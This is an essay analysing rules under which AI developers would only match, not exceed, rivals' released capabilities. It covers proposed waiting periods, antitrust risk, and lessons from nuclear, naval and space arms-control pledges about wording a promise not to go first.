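Immanuel Kant's universal-law test, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is the classic way to turn this result into a moral criticism. Kant asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same maxim, or principle behind an act. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man couldn't borrow. Christine Korsgaard, in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), defends the reading that a maxim fails when everyone adopting it would defeat the purpose of the person acting on it.

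On that reading, whether the rule passes the test depends on why a developer adopts it. A developer that only wants to avoid raising the highest capability available to the public gets what it wants if every developer adopts the rule. But if it wants to keep selling better models while others take responsibility for going first, universal adoption defeats its purpose, because no rival would release a better model for it to match. Anthropic's plan in 2022, as Gwern described it, was closer to the second purpose, because the company would catch up whenever a rival moved ahead.

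But the test also seems to condemn harmless habits. Someone who buys only second-hand clothes relies on other people to buy new ones. If everyone did this, the supply would run out, yet hardly anyone thinks this buyer is doing wrong. Kant's defenders can answer that the buyer's real maxim is to buy second-hand while others are selling and otherwise buy new. Everyone could act on that. However, people can add conditions until almost any maxim passes, so the condition has to be one they would really act on.

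A developer can add such a condition to its rule. With invented numbers, it might read:

"If no rival release has raised our ceiling for 12 months, we will announce whether we are keeping the ceiling or replacing this rule with a limit based on our own safeguards. We will give 90 days' notice before releasing anything above the ceiling."

One weakness of the comparison with clothes is that second-hand buyers have nothing against people who buy new. If a developer thinks every advance adds to the danger, but needs someone else to make the advance before it can sell its next model, it is more like a person who condemns poaching and buys second-hand ivory. Whether that is wrong depends largely on whether the purchases encourage poachers or, in the case of AI, whether close followers speed up the leader.

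Some people would welcome the freeze. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain capabilities considerably as it approached transformative AI. For a reader who agrees, the stronger objection is that a matching rule freezes only the capabilities of released models, so companies can go on building stronger ones in private.

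### One company's rule and an industry's policy

A single company should judge the rule by what changes if no one else adopts it, while a government or an industry body should judge it by what happens when everyone complies, and the answers can differ a great deal. The table shows how high the public frontier would go without D if A, B and C released the strongest models the rule allowed.

| Who adopts the rule | Public frontier |
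|---|---|
| Nobody | 130 |
| C, B, or both | 130 |
| A alone, or A and C | 120 |
| A and B | 110 |
| All three | 100 |

Until A joins, restraint by the other developers has no effect that the public would notice. If A joins, the frontier drops by A's lead over the best developer outside the rule, which here is 10 points. But A also gives up the most by joining, so voluntary adoption is likely to start with the companies whose adoption matters least.

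The objection that the rule gives the lead to the least careful company is partly right. Suppose company A is careful, company B is not, and only A adopts the rule. B then sells the first model at every new level of capability, so customers and governments face each new danger with B's safeguards in place. B also earns money that A would have earned and can spend it on chips.

Still, B would have released its 120-point model anyway. In the short run, A's restraint keeps a stronger model off the market without adding a careless one, and A can offer a safer model at the same level as soon as B releases its own. A also keeps its 130-point model for research. The objection becomes stronger over several years, as B's extra revenue accumulates. It applies more strongly to a company that stops altogether, because that company would fall behind its rivals.

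Some critics think a company should stop anyway. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees and published that July, says that each company and each country has strong competitive reasons not to slow down alone. Both can be true, since a company that ought to stop may still be unlikely to do so.

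### Limits that can rise without a leader

If every developer is to follow a rule while progress continues, the limit must be able to rise without a rival first releasing a more capable model. It could rise over time, as safeguards improve, or when a public authority decides to raise it.

The July statement asks for the means to set such limits. Its 1,171 signatories, who include Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI, want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They say the world "may need the option to buy time", which is weaker than asking for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before governments get involved.

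Amodei went further in September, writing that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October post by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company was still working out whether and how to put the new ideas into policy language.

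By 30 November Amodei had proposed a more definite rule. A developer that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Every developer could follow this rule at the same time, because each developer's wait starts when it finishes its own model and doesn't depend on what its rivals have done.

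The length of the wait matters a lot when new models come quickly. If a company finishes a stronger model every 75 days, about the interval between the launches of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a 14-day wait lets its researchers use the newest model for 61 of every 75 days. A 60-day wait leaves them 15 days. With a 90-day wait, they never get to use the newest model, because the company finishes another one before the wait ends.

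Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for its own trial, shorter than the 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presented the difference as a sign of competitive pressure. Amodei can consistently ask for a longer wait by law than he will accept alone, since a law would bind his rivals too. But a 14-day trial provides little evidence about whether a company could work under a 90-day wait.

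Two critics have estimated how much delay the waits would cause. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days, which he considers pitifully short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays automation of AI research by about two months and automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

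Lifland is more sympathetic to the idea than Häggström but estimates a smaller benefit. This is probably mainly because Häggström generously assumes no progress during each wait, though the two also measure the delay to different events. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. He also assumes that companies start waiting in January 2027 and wait after every small improvement, which is stricter than a rule about "significantly greater" capabilities.

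The six-week training delay looks less important by the same method. Lifland estimates that moving the start of pretraining from November to January delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models, to safety and security work. This reassignment may slow its research more than the later start date does.

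Anthropic's six-week delay applies to training its next model, while its separate pause in general releases lasts until it has better classifiers for catching misuse. Only the pause in releases would count under a match-not-exceed rule. Some reports confused the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay in releasing the company's latest model.

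The AI Futures Project has proposed stricter rules that all American companies could follow. One would bar them from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would then normally get a model before the company could use it to build the next one, the reverse of what happens when everyone adopts a matching rule. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have little reason to object, since they would expect a nine-month wait to slow research very little.

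Another proposal would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would have to publish the results, which would help its rivals too.

OpenAI published its proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what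 models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh in principle, since a moving limit still restrains a company if someone else decides when it moves. But the criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because no one else makes that decision yet.

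| Rule | What lets a company go further | If everyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Match-not-exceed | A rival's release | Better releases stop; private research continues |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days after training | Research slows slightly |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Research slows more |
| AI Futures Project's version | Nine months after training | Research relies on much older models |
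| OpenAI's thresholds | Proof of enough safeguards | Progress continues when the proof is accepted |

Amodei also supports thresholds. According to Johnson, Amodei considered limiting the computing power spent on AI research but preferred to block the training or deployment of models without matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, but the two disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

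### What "advances the frontier" means

Anthropic's trial applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", while Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Neither phrase specifies a number or a model to compare with. In the table, the company's previous best model scores 90, the best public model scores 100, and the best model inside any rival company scores 110.

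| Meaning of "advances the frontier" | New model scores 98 | New model scores 105 | New model scores 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the company's own best | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Beats every public model | No wait | Wait | Wait |
| Beats every model anywhere | No wait | No wait | Wait |

The last meaning is almost impossible to apply, since companies don't know what models their rivals have in-house. The middle one exempts followers, because a company whose new model only equals the best rival product could use it for research immediately, even if the model was ten points better than anything its researchers had used before. The strictest meaning compares the model with the company's own best, and it is the only one that makes every developer wait, including followers.

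A company could still avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of them "significantly" better than the last. The solution is to compare each new model with the strongest one that has already completed a wait:

"We will wait 90 days after training a model before using it to make later models more capable if it scores more than two points above the strongest model that has completed this wait. An independent evaluator will score both models. The wait applies whether or not we release the model, and regardless of what our rivals have built."

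The two-point threshold is invented. The clause also needs a line on safety research, which Anthropic's trial exempts, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That exemption is sensible but easy to abuse, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would allow such exemptions only if auditors could apply them without too much complexity or cheating.

### Antitrust

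Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A company can decide alone to hold back a model without making any agreement, but two companies that agree on when to launch, or how good their products may be, limit what customers can buy.

If developers agreed to adopt the rule together, a good motive might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. An older case concerned the timing of new technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The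 companies settled, so the case is better evidence of what worried officials than of how a court would have ruled.

The legal risk of a match-not-exceed rule grows as more companies adopt it. One company applying its own rule to public test scores is fairly safe. If every leading company adopted the same rule within a few weeks, nobody would sell anything better than what was already on the market. A cartel trying to avoid the cost of competing on quality would seek the same result. Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement, but private messages or promises to follow the rule if others do could help prove one.

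Public support for another company's proposal is weaker evidence of a deal. Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, and Parekh recounts that several rival executives endorsed it within hours. Their endorsements don't show a binding deal, particularly since the essay asked for government involvement. But even a weak lawsuit would cost money, so company lawyers have a reason to discourage such conversations between rivals.

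Governments could support the rule with an antitrust waiver that lets companies discuss thresholds and waiting times directly. The waiver could also allow an agreement that mainly protects their profits, so it would have to exclude prices, customers and ordinary launch dates.

Guidance from regulators would probably be quicker to obtain than a statute, but private customers could still sue even if the Justice Department said it didn't plan to challenge an arrangement. A statute that set the waiting period would protect companies better, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

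Until a law exists, a developer that wants a matching rule should adopt it alone, base it on public information, and avoid discussing launch dates with competitors. Publishing its measurements is safer than exchanging them privately. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores in November, though he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

The clause suggested earlier for delays ends a company's delay early only if a rival close behind has not made a similar promise, so one company's restraint depends partly on another's. This makes the promise fairer, but it also makes the promise look more like an agreement, so a company should take legal advice before publishing it.

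## Wording a pledge not to be first: lessons from arms control

A developer that follows a match-not-exceed rule lets rivals move first. States have made similar pledges not to be the first to introduce, test or deploy a weapon, and the Royal Navy followed such a policy in the nineteenth century without a pledge. Unlike a matching rule, most of these not-first pledges don't limit how far a state may go once another has moved. The governments that made them had lawyers and intelligence agencies but still argued about single words.

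### Israel and the word "introduce"

Israeli governments have promised since the mid-1960s that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The wording became a problem in November 1968, when Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador to the United States, and Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defense, were negotiating Israel's purchase of 50 American Phantom fighter aircraft. American officials hoped to use the sale to make Israel sign the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

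Warnke did not know how far Israel's nuclear programme had advanced. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reports that Israel reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and decided not to carry out a test. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* adds that some CIA officials recognised this at the time. In January 1968 the State Department was still fairly confident that Israel had no weapons programme.

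In October 1968 Warnke asked for assurances that Israel would not make or acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, would let Americans inspect certain sites twice a year, and would sign the NPT. Rabin rejected the draft article on these points on 8 November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said Israel had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel". He also disliked the word "inspect". Americans already visited Dimona, the site of Israel's reactor, but Rabin regarded them as guests, not inspectors. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead, but this did not resolve the disagreement, because he also wanted access to the missile sites.

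Four days later Warnke tried to pin down what the promise meant. Rabin said he would not consider a weapon to be a weapon unless it had been tested and other countries knew about it. Warnke asked whether this meant that "an unadvertised, untested nuclear device is not a nuclear weapon". Rabin said yes, according to the record quoted in *Israel's Nuclear Weapons, 2014* (Kristensen and Norris, 2014). Warnke did not accept this, and pointed out that the United States had dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first.

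The table applies the two definitions to four situations.

| Situation | Has Israel "introduced" a weapon? Warnke's view | Rabin's view |
|---|---|---|
| All the parts are ready, but nobody has assembled them | Unclear | No |
| Israel has an assembled device, secret and untested | Yes | No |
| Israel has announced a device but not tested it | Yes | Yes |
| Israel has tested a device but not announced it | Yes | Unclear |

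The case in the first row was a real possibility. In April 1969 a senior State Department official suggested that Israel might follow a "last wire" approach, with every component at hand and only final assembly and testing left to do.

Warnke later told one of the two historians that Rabin's definition made him realise that Israel already had the bomb. This is a good reason to ask for definitions early, since people tend to define a word to exclude what they have already done.

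The negotiators then gave up on a joint text and exchanged letters, so that neither side had to endorse the other's terms. Rabin repeated Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Warnke replied that the United States would treat "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" as introduction, in a letter reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Rabin worried that this might look like Israeli agreement, so Warnke changed his last sentence. Both governments could now cite the same promise while interpreting it differently.

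President Nixon's officials tried again in July 1969, asking Rabin to confirm that not introducing weapons meant not possessing them. In October, Richardson (1969), the State Department's second-ranking official, reported the answer to Nixon in a memorandum, *Israel's Nuclear Program*. Introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Richardson said this did not directly answer the question. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the answer was useful because the NPT also distinguished between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, so the administration could claim for the record that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear-weapon state.

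The United States could have insisted on its own definition, because the sales contract let it cancel in "unusual and compelling circumstances". The Defense Department thought a threat to cut off conventional arms could work, with perhaps a 75% chance of avoiding a public quarrel, but the State Department feared it would drive Israel towards nuclear weapons faster. Nixon decided against using the Phantoms as leverage. After he met Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, in September 1969, the White House stopped pressing, and it later ended the visits to Dimona, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). Kristensen and Norris estimated in 2014 that Israel had about 80 warheads.

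Many people reportedly regard Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East as a deception, since a country that builds warheads and the missiles to carry them has introduced nuclear weapons by any ordinary use of the word. That criticism seems right about the public wording but less fair to Rabin, who explained his definition of "introduce" before the American sale of Phantom jets went through. Kissinger still complained that Israel had persistently deceived the United States about the programme itself.

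Even as Israel interpreted it, the promise also had some effect. Israel has never openly tested a weapon or officially confirmed that it has one. The main doubt concerns 1979, when an American satellite detected what looked like a nuclear flash over the southern Indian Ocean, which rumours linked to Israel. American officials in 1969 worried about how Arab states would react to a known Israeli bomb, so a hidden arsenal was probably less provocative than an open one.

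If an AI developer promises not to be first to "deploy" or "introduce" a capability, the same question arises of whether it may have the capability without showing it. A match-not-exceed rule settles the question by permitting stronger models in-house, but the developer should state that permission explicitly in the pledge. A table like the one above, listing doubtful cases with an answer to each, would also help. If a government or an investor relies on the promise, both sides should sign one definition, because separate letters with different definitions would leave them disagreeing about what was promised.

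### The nuclear test pause and France

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and did not resume for almost three years. They had no treaty, and each government made its own promise, with its own terms for ending it.

| Government | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | From August 1958: no tests for a year once talks began in Geneva, later extended to the end of 1959 | A Soviet test; from January 1960, the United States considered itself free to resume after giving notice |
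| Britain | Much the same at first; from August 1959, no tests while the talks remained useful | Failure of the talks |
| Soviet Union | From August 1959: no tests | A resumption of testing by the Western powers |

The arrangement nearly failed at once. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November 1958, just after the talks opened. President Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its promise, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. Eisenhower's patience let the pause last nearly three years, when a strict reading of the promise would have ended it in the first week.

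The word "test" was also ambiguous. During the pause, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran about three dozen experiments in which a small amount of nuclear material reacted, releasing less energy than a pound of ordinary explosive. The experiments had a respectable purpose, which was to learn whether warheads might go off in an accident. But the Eisenhower administration, which had made the promise not to test, also decided in secret that these experiments did not count as weapon tests.

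France, which was not a party to the Geneva talks and had made no promise, caused more trouble. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961.

Soviet officials complained that France, a NATO member, was testing while its allies claimed to be holding back. Western governments could answer that they did not control France and that the United States had refused to share its weapon designs with the French. The wording of the Soviet promise did not clearly support either side. It depended on the Western powers *resuming* their tests, and although France was a Western power, it had never tested before 1960, so it was starting tests rather than resuming them.

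At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the crisis over Berlin, Western military preparations and the French tests. It began on 1 September and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

French testing was probably more an excuse than a cause for the Soviet Union to resume its own tests. France's last test came four months before the Soviet announcement, its programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his weapon scientists in July to prepare for an autumn series. The Berlin crisis mattered far more. But such an excuse is much easier to use when a pledge doesn't state whose actions count. If the three governments had agreed in 1959 whether a French test would end the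 pause, Khrushchev would have had one less argument for resuming tests.

The failure of the testing moratorium made later informal promises harder to get. According to an official history of the US disarmament agency held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), the United States had found a moratorium unacceptable since the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in 1964 it still opposed suspending all underground tests without a formal agreement. The same history mentions a proposal based on a threshold of about 4.75 on the seismic scale, the level at which other countries could detect and identify an underground test without visiting the site. The United States did not comment on the proposal. The idea is still useful to a drafter because it sets the limit at a level outsiders can measure.

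AI developers have allies too. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it. If Google released a stronger model, Anthropic would need to know whether its rule counted Google as a rival, whose release it could match, or as a partner. Either answer could work if the rule stated it in advance. A developer that waits until such a release to decide will choose the answer that suits it, and others will doubt its reasons.

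### The Royal Navy and the ironclad

For a while, Britain's Admiralty preferred to let other countries innovate first, though it never promised to. Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, writes that Britain deliberately let France take the lead in developing ironclads, warships with iron armour. Britain had much more shipbuilding capacity and expected to out-build France if it had to. By March 1858 the British had designed a wooden-hulled ironclad, but they did not build it because they did not want to start an arms race.

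Historians usually credit the policy to Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw the navy's ship designs as Surveyor of the Navy. In the version they quote, he advised in 1858 that a country with so large a fleet should not adopt costly new types of warship until foreign powers built them and left it no choice. This fits Lambert's account of what Britain did.

People at the time could not check what Walker had written. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir Charles Napier asked on 17 March 1859 for copies of Walker's letters to the Admiralty from the previous year. Sir John Pakington, the minister responsible for the navy, refused because the letters were confidential, and said he had already given the House of Commons their substance. Napier replied that he wanted the letters themselves, not extracts. It is also hard to find out what Amodei told early investors.

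France laid down *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad, in March 1858. Britain ordered HMS *Warrior* in reply 14 months later.

| | *Gloire* | *Warrior* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Laid down March 1858 | Ordered May 1859 |
| Completion | August 1860 | October 1861 |
| Hull | Wood | Iron |
| Displacement | 5,618 tonnes | 9,284 tonnes |
| Speed | 13 knots | 14 knots |
| Armour | 120 mm | 114 mm |

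*Warrior* was better than any warship then afloat. It was 65% heavier than the French ship it was built to answer, a little faster, and made of a better material, and it cost almost twice as much as a wooden battleship. Its armour was slightly thinner, but few people would have believed a British official who claimed, on that measure alone, that Britain had not even matched France.

Lambert reports that in June 1859, a month after Britain ordered *Warrior*, France responded by ordering two larger ironclads. After successful trials of *Gloire* in 1860, France ordered ten more ironclads and nine armoured floating batteries. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* recounts that Walker went on to design another British class, the *Valiant*. The race faded after December 1861, when the French government stopped raising extra money without consulting the legislature. France did not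 finish the ironclads it had ordered in 1860 until 1865–1867.

The British response is defensible. The French built *Gloire* cheaply to attack dockyards close to home, while Britain needed ships that could control the open ocean, so a copy of *Gloire* would have had limited use. Lambert also argues that Lord Palmerston, prime minister from June 1859, never thought the French ironclads were a serious threat. Palmerston spent most of the extra money he raised on fortifying the dockyards and on activity outside Europe, and the forts did much to defeat the French plan. A country can sometimes answer a new weapon with a defence instead of a matching weapon. An AI developer could likewise respond to a rival's hacking model by helping defenders fix their software, without changing its own public model.

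Waiting worked well as a strategy for Britain, because France took the first technical risks and Britain then built something better. But a speaker in Hansard complained that Britain had kept building obsolete ships long after other European countries had seen the need for change. The policy also had little measurable effect in preventing an arms race. Britain had its own ironclad design ready by the month France laid down *Gloire*, so the two navies were probably no more than a year or two apart whatever Britain decided.

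Walker's policy controlled when Britain would move but set no limit on how far it would go in reply. Britain's naval strategy depended on exceeding its rivals, and from 1817 to 1904 it aimed for a fleet equal to the next two navies combined. Whoever has the most capacity gives up the least by promising to let others go first, because they can quickly catch up and then pass the others. If the AI company with the most computing power promised only that it would not go first, its rivals would not know where it meant to stop. To turn that promise into a matching rule, the company would have to add "and no further than they have gone."

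### Weapons in space

In August 1983 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, told visiting American senators that the Soviet Union would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into outer space. The promise would hold as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained.

"First" was an odd word for Andropov to choose, because the Soviet Union had been testing an anti-satellite weapon since 1968, most recently in June 1982. A rocket carried the weapon into orbit, where it approached its target and exploded. Andropov was in effect offering to stop. An AI company in the lead could do the same by promising not to be the first to release models above a certain level, counting only releases from the day of the promise.

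The phrase "put into outer space" was a bigger problem, because each side could keep a working weapon and still say that it had put nothing in space. The American weapon then in development was a missile that an F-15 fighter fired upwards at a satellite. It never entered orbit, so on a literal reading the United States could finish, test and use it without putting a weapon in space. The Soviet interceptor did enter orbit, but only on the day of an attack, and it could stay on the ground until then.

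The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it had found no further limits on anti-satellite weapons worth agreeing to. It thought that verification would be difficult and that too many other systems, including long-range missiles and manoeuvrable spacecraft, could also destroy satellites. In September 1985 the United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from an F-15. Days earlier, the official Soviet news agency had warned that such a test would free the Soviet Union from its promise.

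The Soviet Union did not resume its own tests. Part of the reason may be that the US Congress barred the air force that December from testing the missile against objects in space unless the Soviet Union carried out another anti-satellite test. The air force gave up the programme in 1988. Congress had tied the ban to an event that both countries could observe, an attack on an object in orbit, and this probably did more to keep them from testing than Andropov's wording. It also helped that the American programme had become expensive.

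Russia made a broader promise in October 2004, when it declared that it would not be the first to place weapons of any kind in outer space. It has since persuaded other countries to make the same declaration. In December 2014 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution encouraging all states to consider doing so. The United States voted against it and has given three main reasons. The resolution doesn't define a weapon in space, so each country can judge itself by its own unstated standard. Nobody can verify compliance. The resolution also ignores weapons that attack satellites from the ground.

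Later events confirmed all three objections. In July 2020 the United States and Britain accused Russia of testing a weapon when one of its satellites released an object at high speed. Russia said the satellite was there to inspect other spacecraft. Both accounts were possible, because a satellite that can get close enough to another to photograph it can also ram it. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite with a missile fired from the ground, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. This was one of the most dangerous acts by any country in orbit for years, but it did not break the promise because Russia had never placed the missile in space.

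The American objections also suit the United States, which has manoeuvrable satellites of its own and does not want others to restrict them. Russia and China could fairly reply that the United States spent years criticising their drafts without offering a treaty in return. It eventually made a smaller offer in April 2022, when it promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the surface and invited other countries to do the same.

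The US pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles does not depend on who goes first. It also avoids almost all dispute over what counts as a weapon, since anyone with a good radar can see the debris. It is much narrower than Russia's pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, because a country can keep its missiles, improve them, and test them against an empty point in space. I still expect it to cause fewer arguments. A drafter of an AI rule faces the same choice between a broad pledge and one that is easier to check. "We will not be the first to release a dangerous model" covers every dangerous model but doesn't settle which models are dangerous. "We will not sell a model that scores above the best rival on these tests" leaves out a good deal, but outsiders can tell when a company has broken it.

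### The precedents compared

| Pledge or policy | Triggering act | Parties counted | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, from the mid-1960s | "Introducing" nuclear weapons, which might mean possessing them or making them public | Countries in the Middle East | American visits to one site, which later ended | Israel built weapons and has not declared them |
| Test pause, 1958–1961 | A nuclear test | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union; France in dispute | Detection from a distance, unreliable for small underground tests | It held for almost three years, then the Soviet Union resumed |
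| Royal Navy, 1850s | A foreign power building a new type of warship | Mainly France | Reports on foreign shipbuilding | Britain answered with a larger and better ship |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Putting an anti-satellite weapon into space | All countries, with the United States named | Each side's own tracking | The Soviet pause outlasted an American test |
| Russia, 2004 | Placing any weapon in space | All countries | None | Disputes about which satellites are weapons |

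The test pause had the clearest triggering act of the five, but it still ended, because a clear definition cannot keep a government to a promise it no longer wants to keep. The clarity did make the end obvious. Everyone knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, while people still argue about when Israel introduced nuclear weapons.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

New AI models appear much more often than new warships or bombs. Britain took 29 months from ordering *Warrior* to completing it, and France took about as long to build *Gloire*. The leading American AI companies have recently made about two notable launches a month, which would add up to about 58 in 29 months. Diplomats can spend a year arguing over whether one French test counts, but a developer would have to answer a similar question every two weeks, so it needs a standing procedure and an evaluator who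 can apply it quickly.

AI models also improve by degrees, so a pledge not to be "first" suits them poorly. A country either has or hasn't tested a nuclear weapon, but a model that scores 101 can be the first above 100 and barely differ from one that scores 99. A developer could set thresholds and promise not to be the first to cross any of them, but it could still beat the best rival by almost the full gap between thresholds. With thresholds at 100, 110 and 120, for example, it could follow a rival's model scoring 101 with one scoring 109. Thresholds 2 points apart would work almost like a matching rule with a 2-point margin, but would be harder to administer.

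AI models are also much easier to copy than weapons. When France built *Gloire*, other countries could learn from its design, but they still needed shipyards, iron and two years to build their own ships. A country that stole the plans for a bomb would still need plutonium. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it the same day on rented chips. Going first in AI can therefore give others the capability itself, particularly when the developer publishes the weights. This strengthens the case for restraint by whoever is ahead, but makes it less safe to count on a long interval between the first release and the second.

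Governments and AI companies also have different reasons to hide or reveal what they have. A government may want to hide a weapon, as Israel did, because the weapon can deter enemies who only suspect that it exists. A company selling a product wants people to know about it and is more likely to exaggerate than to conceal, so the release that triggers the pledge is easy to see. But a company may keep a model for its own research, where it can be very valuable without any customers. That case closely resembles Israel's, including the visits by outsiders who are allowed to see only what their hosts choose to show them.

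Companies can also make a promise of this kind legally enforceable, whereas no court can force states to keep one. A developer could write its rule into an agreement with an investor or a large customer, who could sue or withdraw if the developer broke it. That would be a stronger commitment than anything Andropov offered the senators. But the investor or customer would have to be willing to use the contract. The United States delivered the Phantom aircraft even though it had a cancellation clause in the sale and a written definition of what would trigger it.
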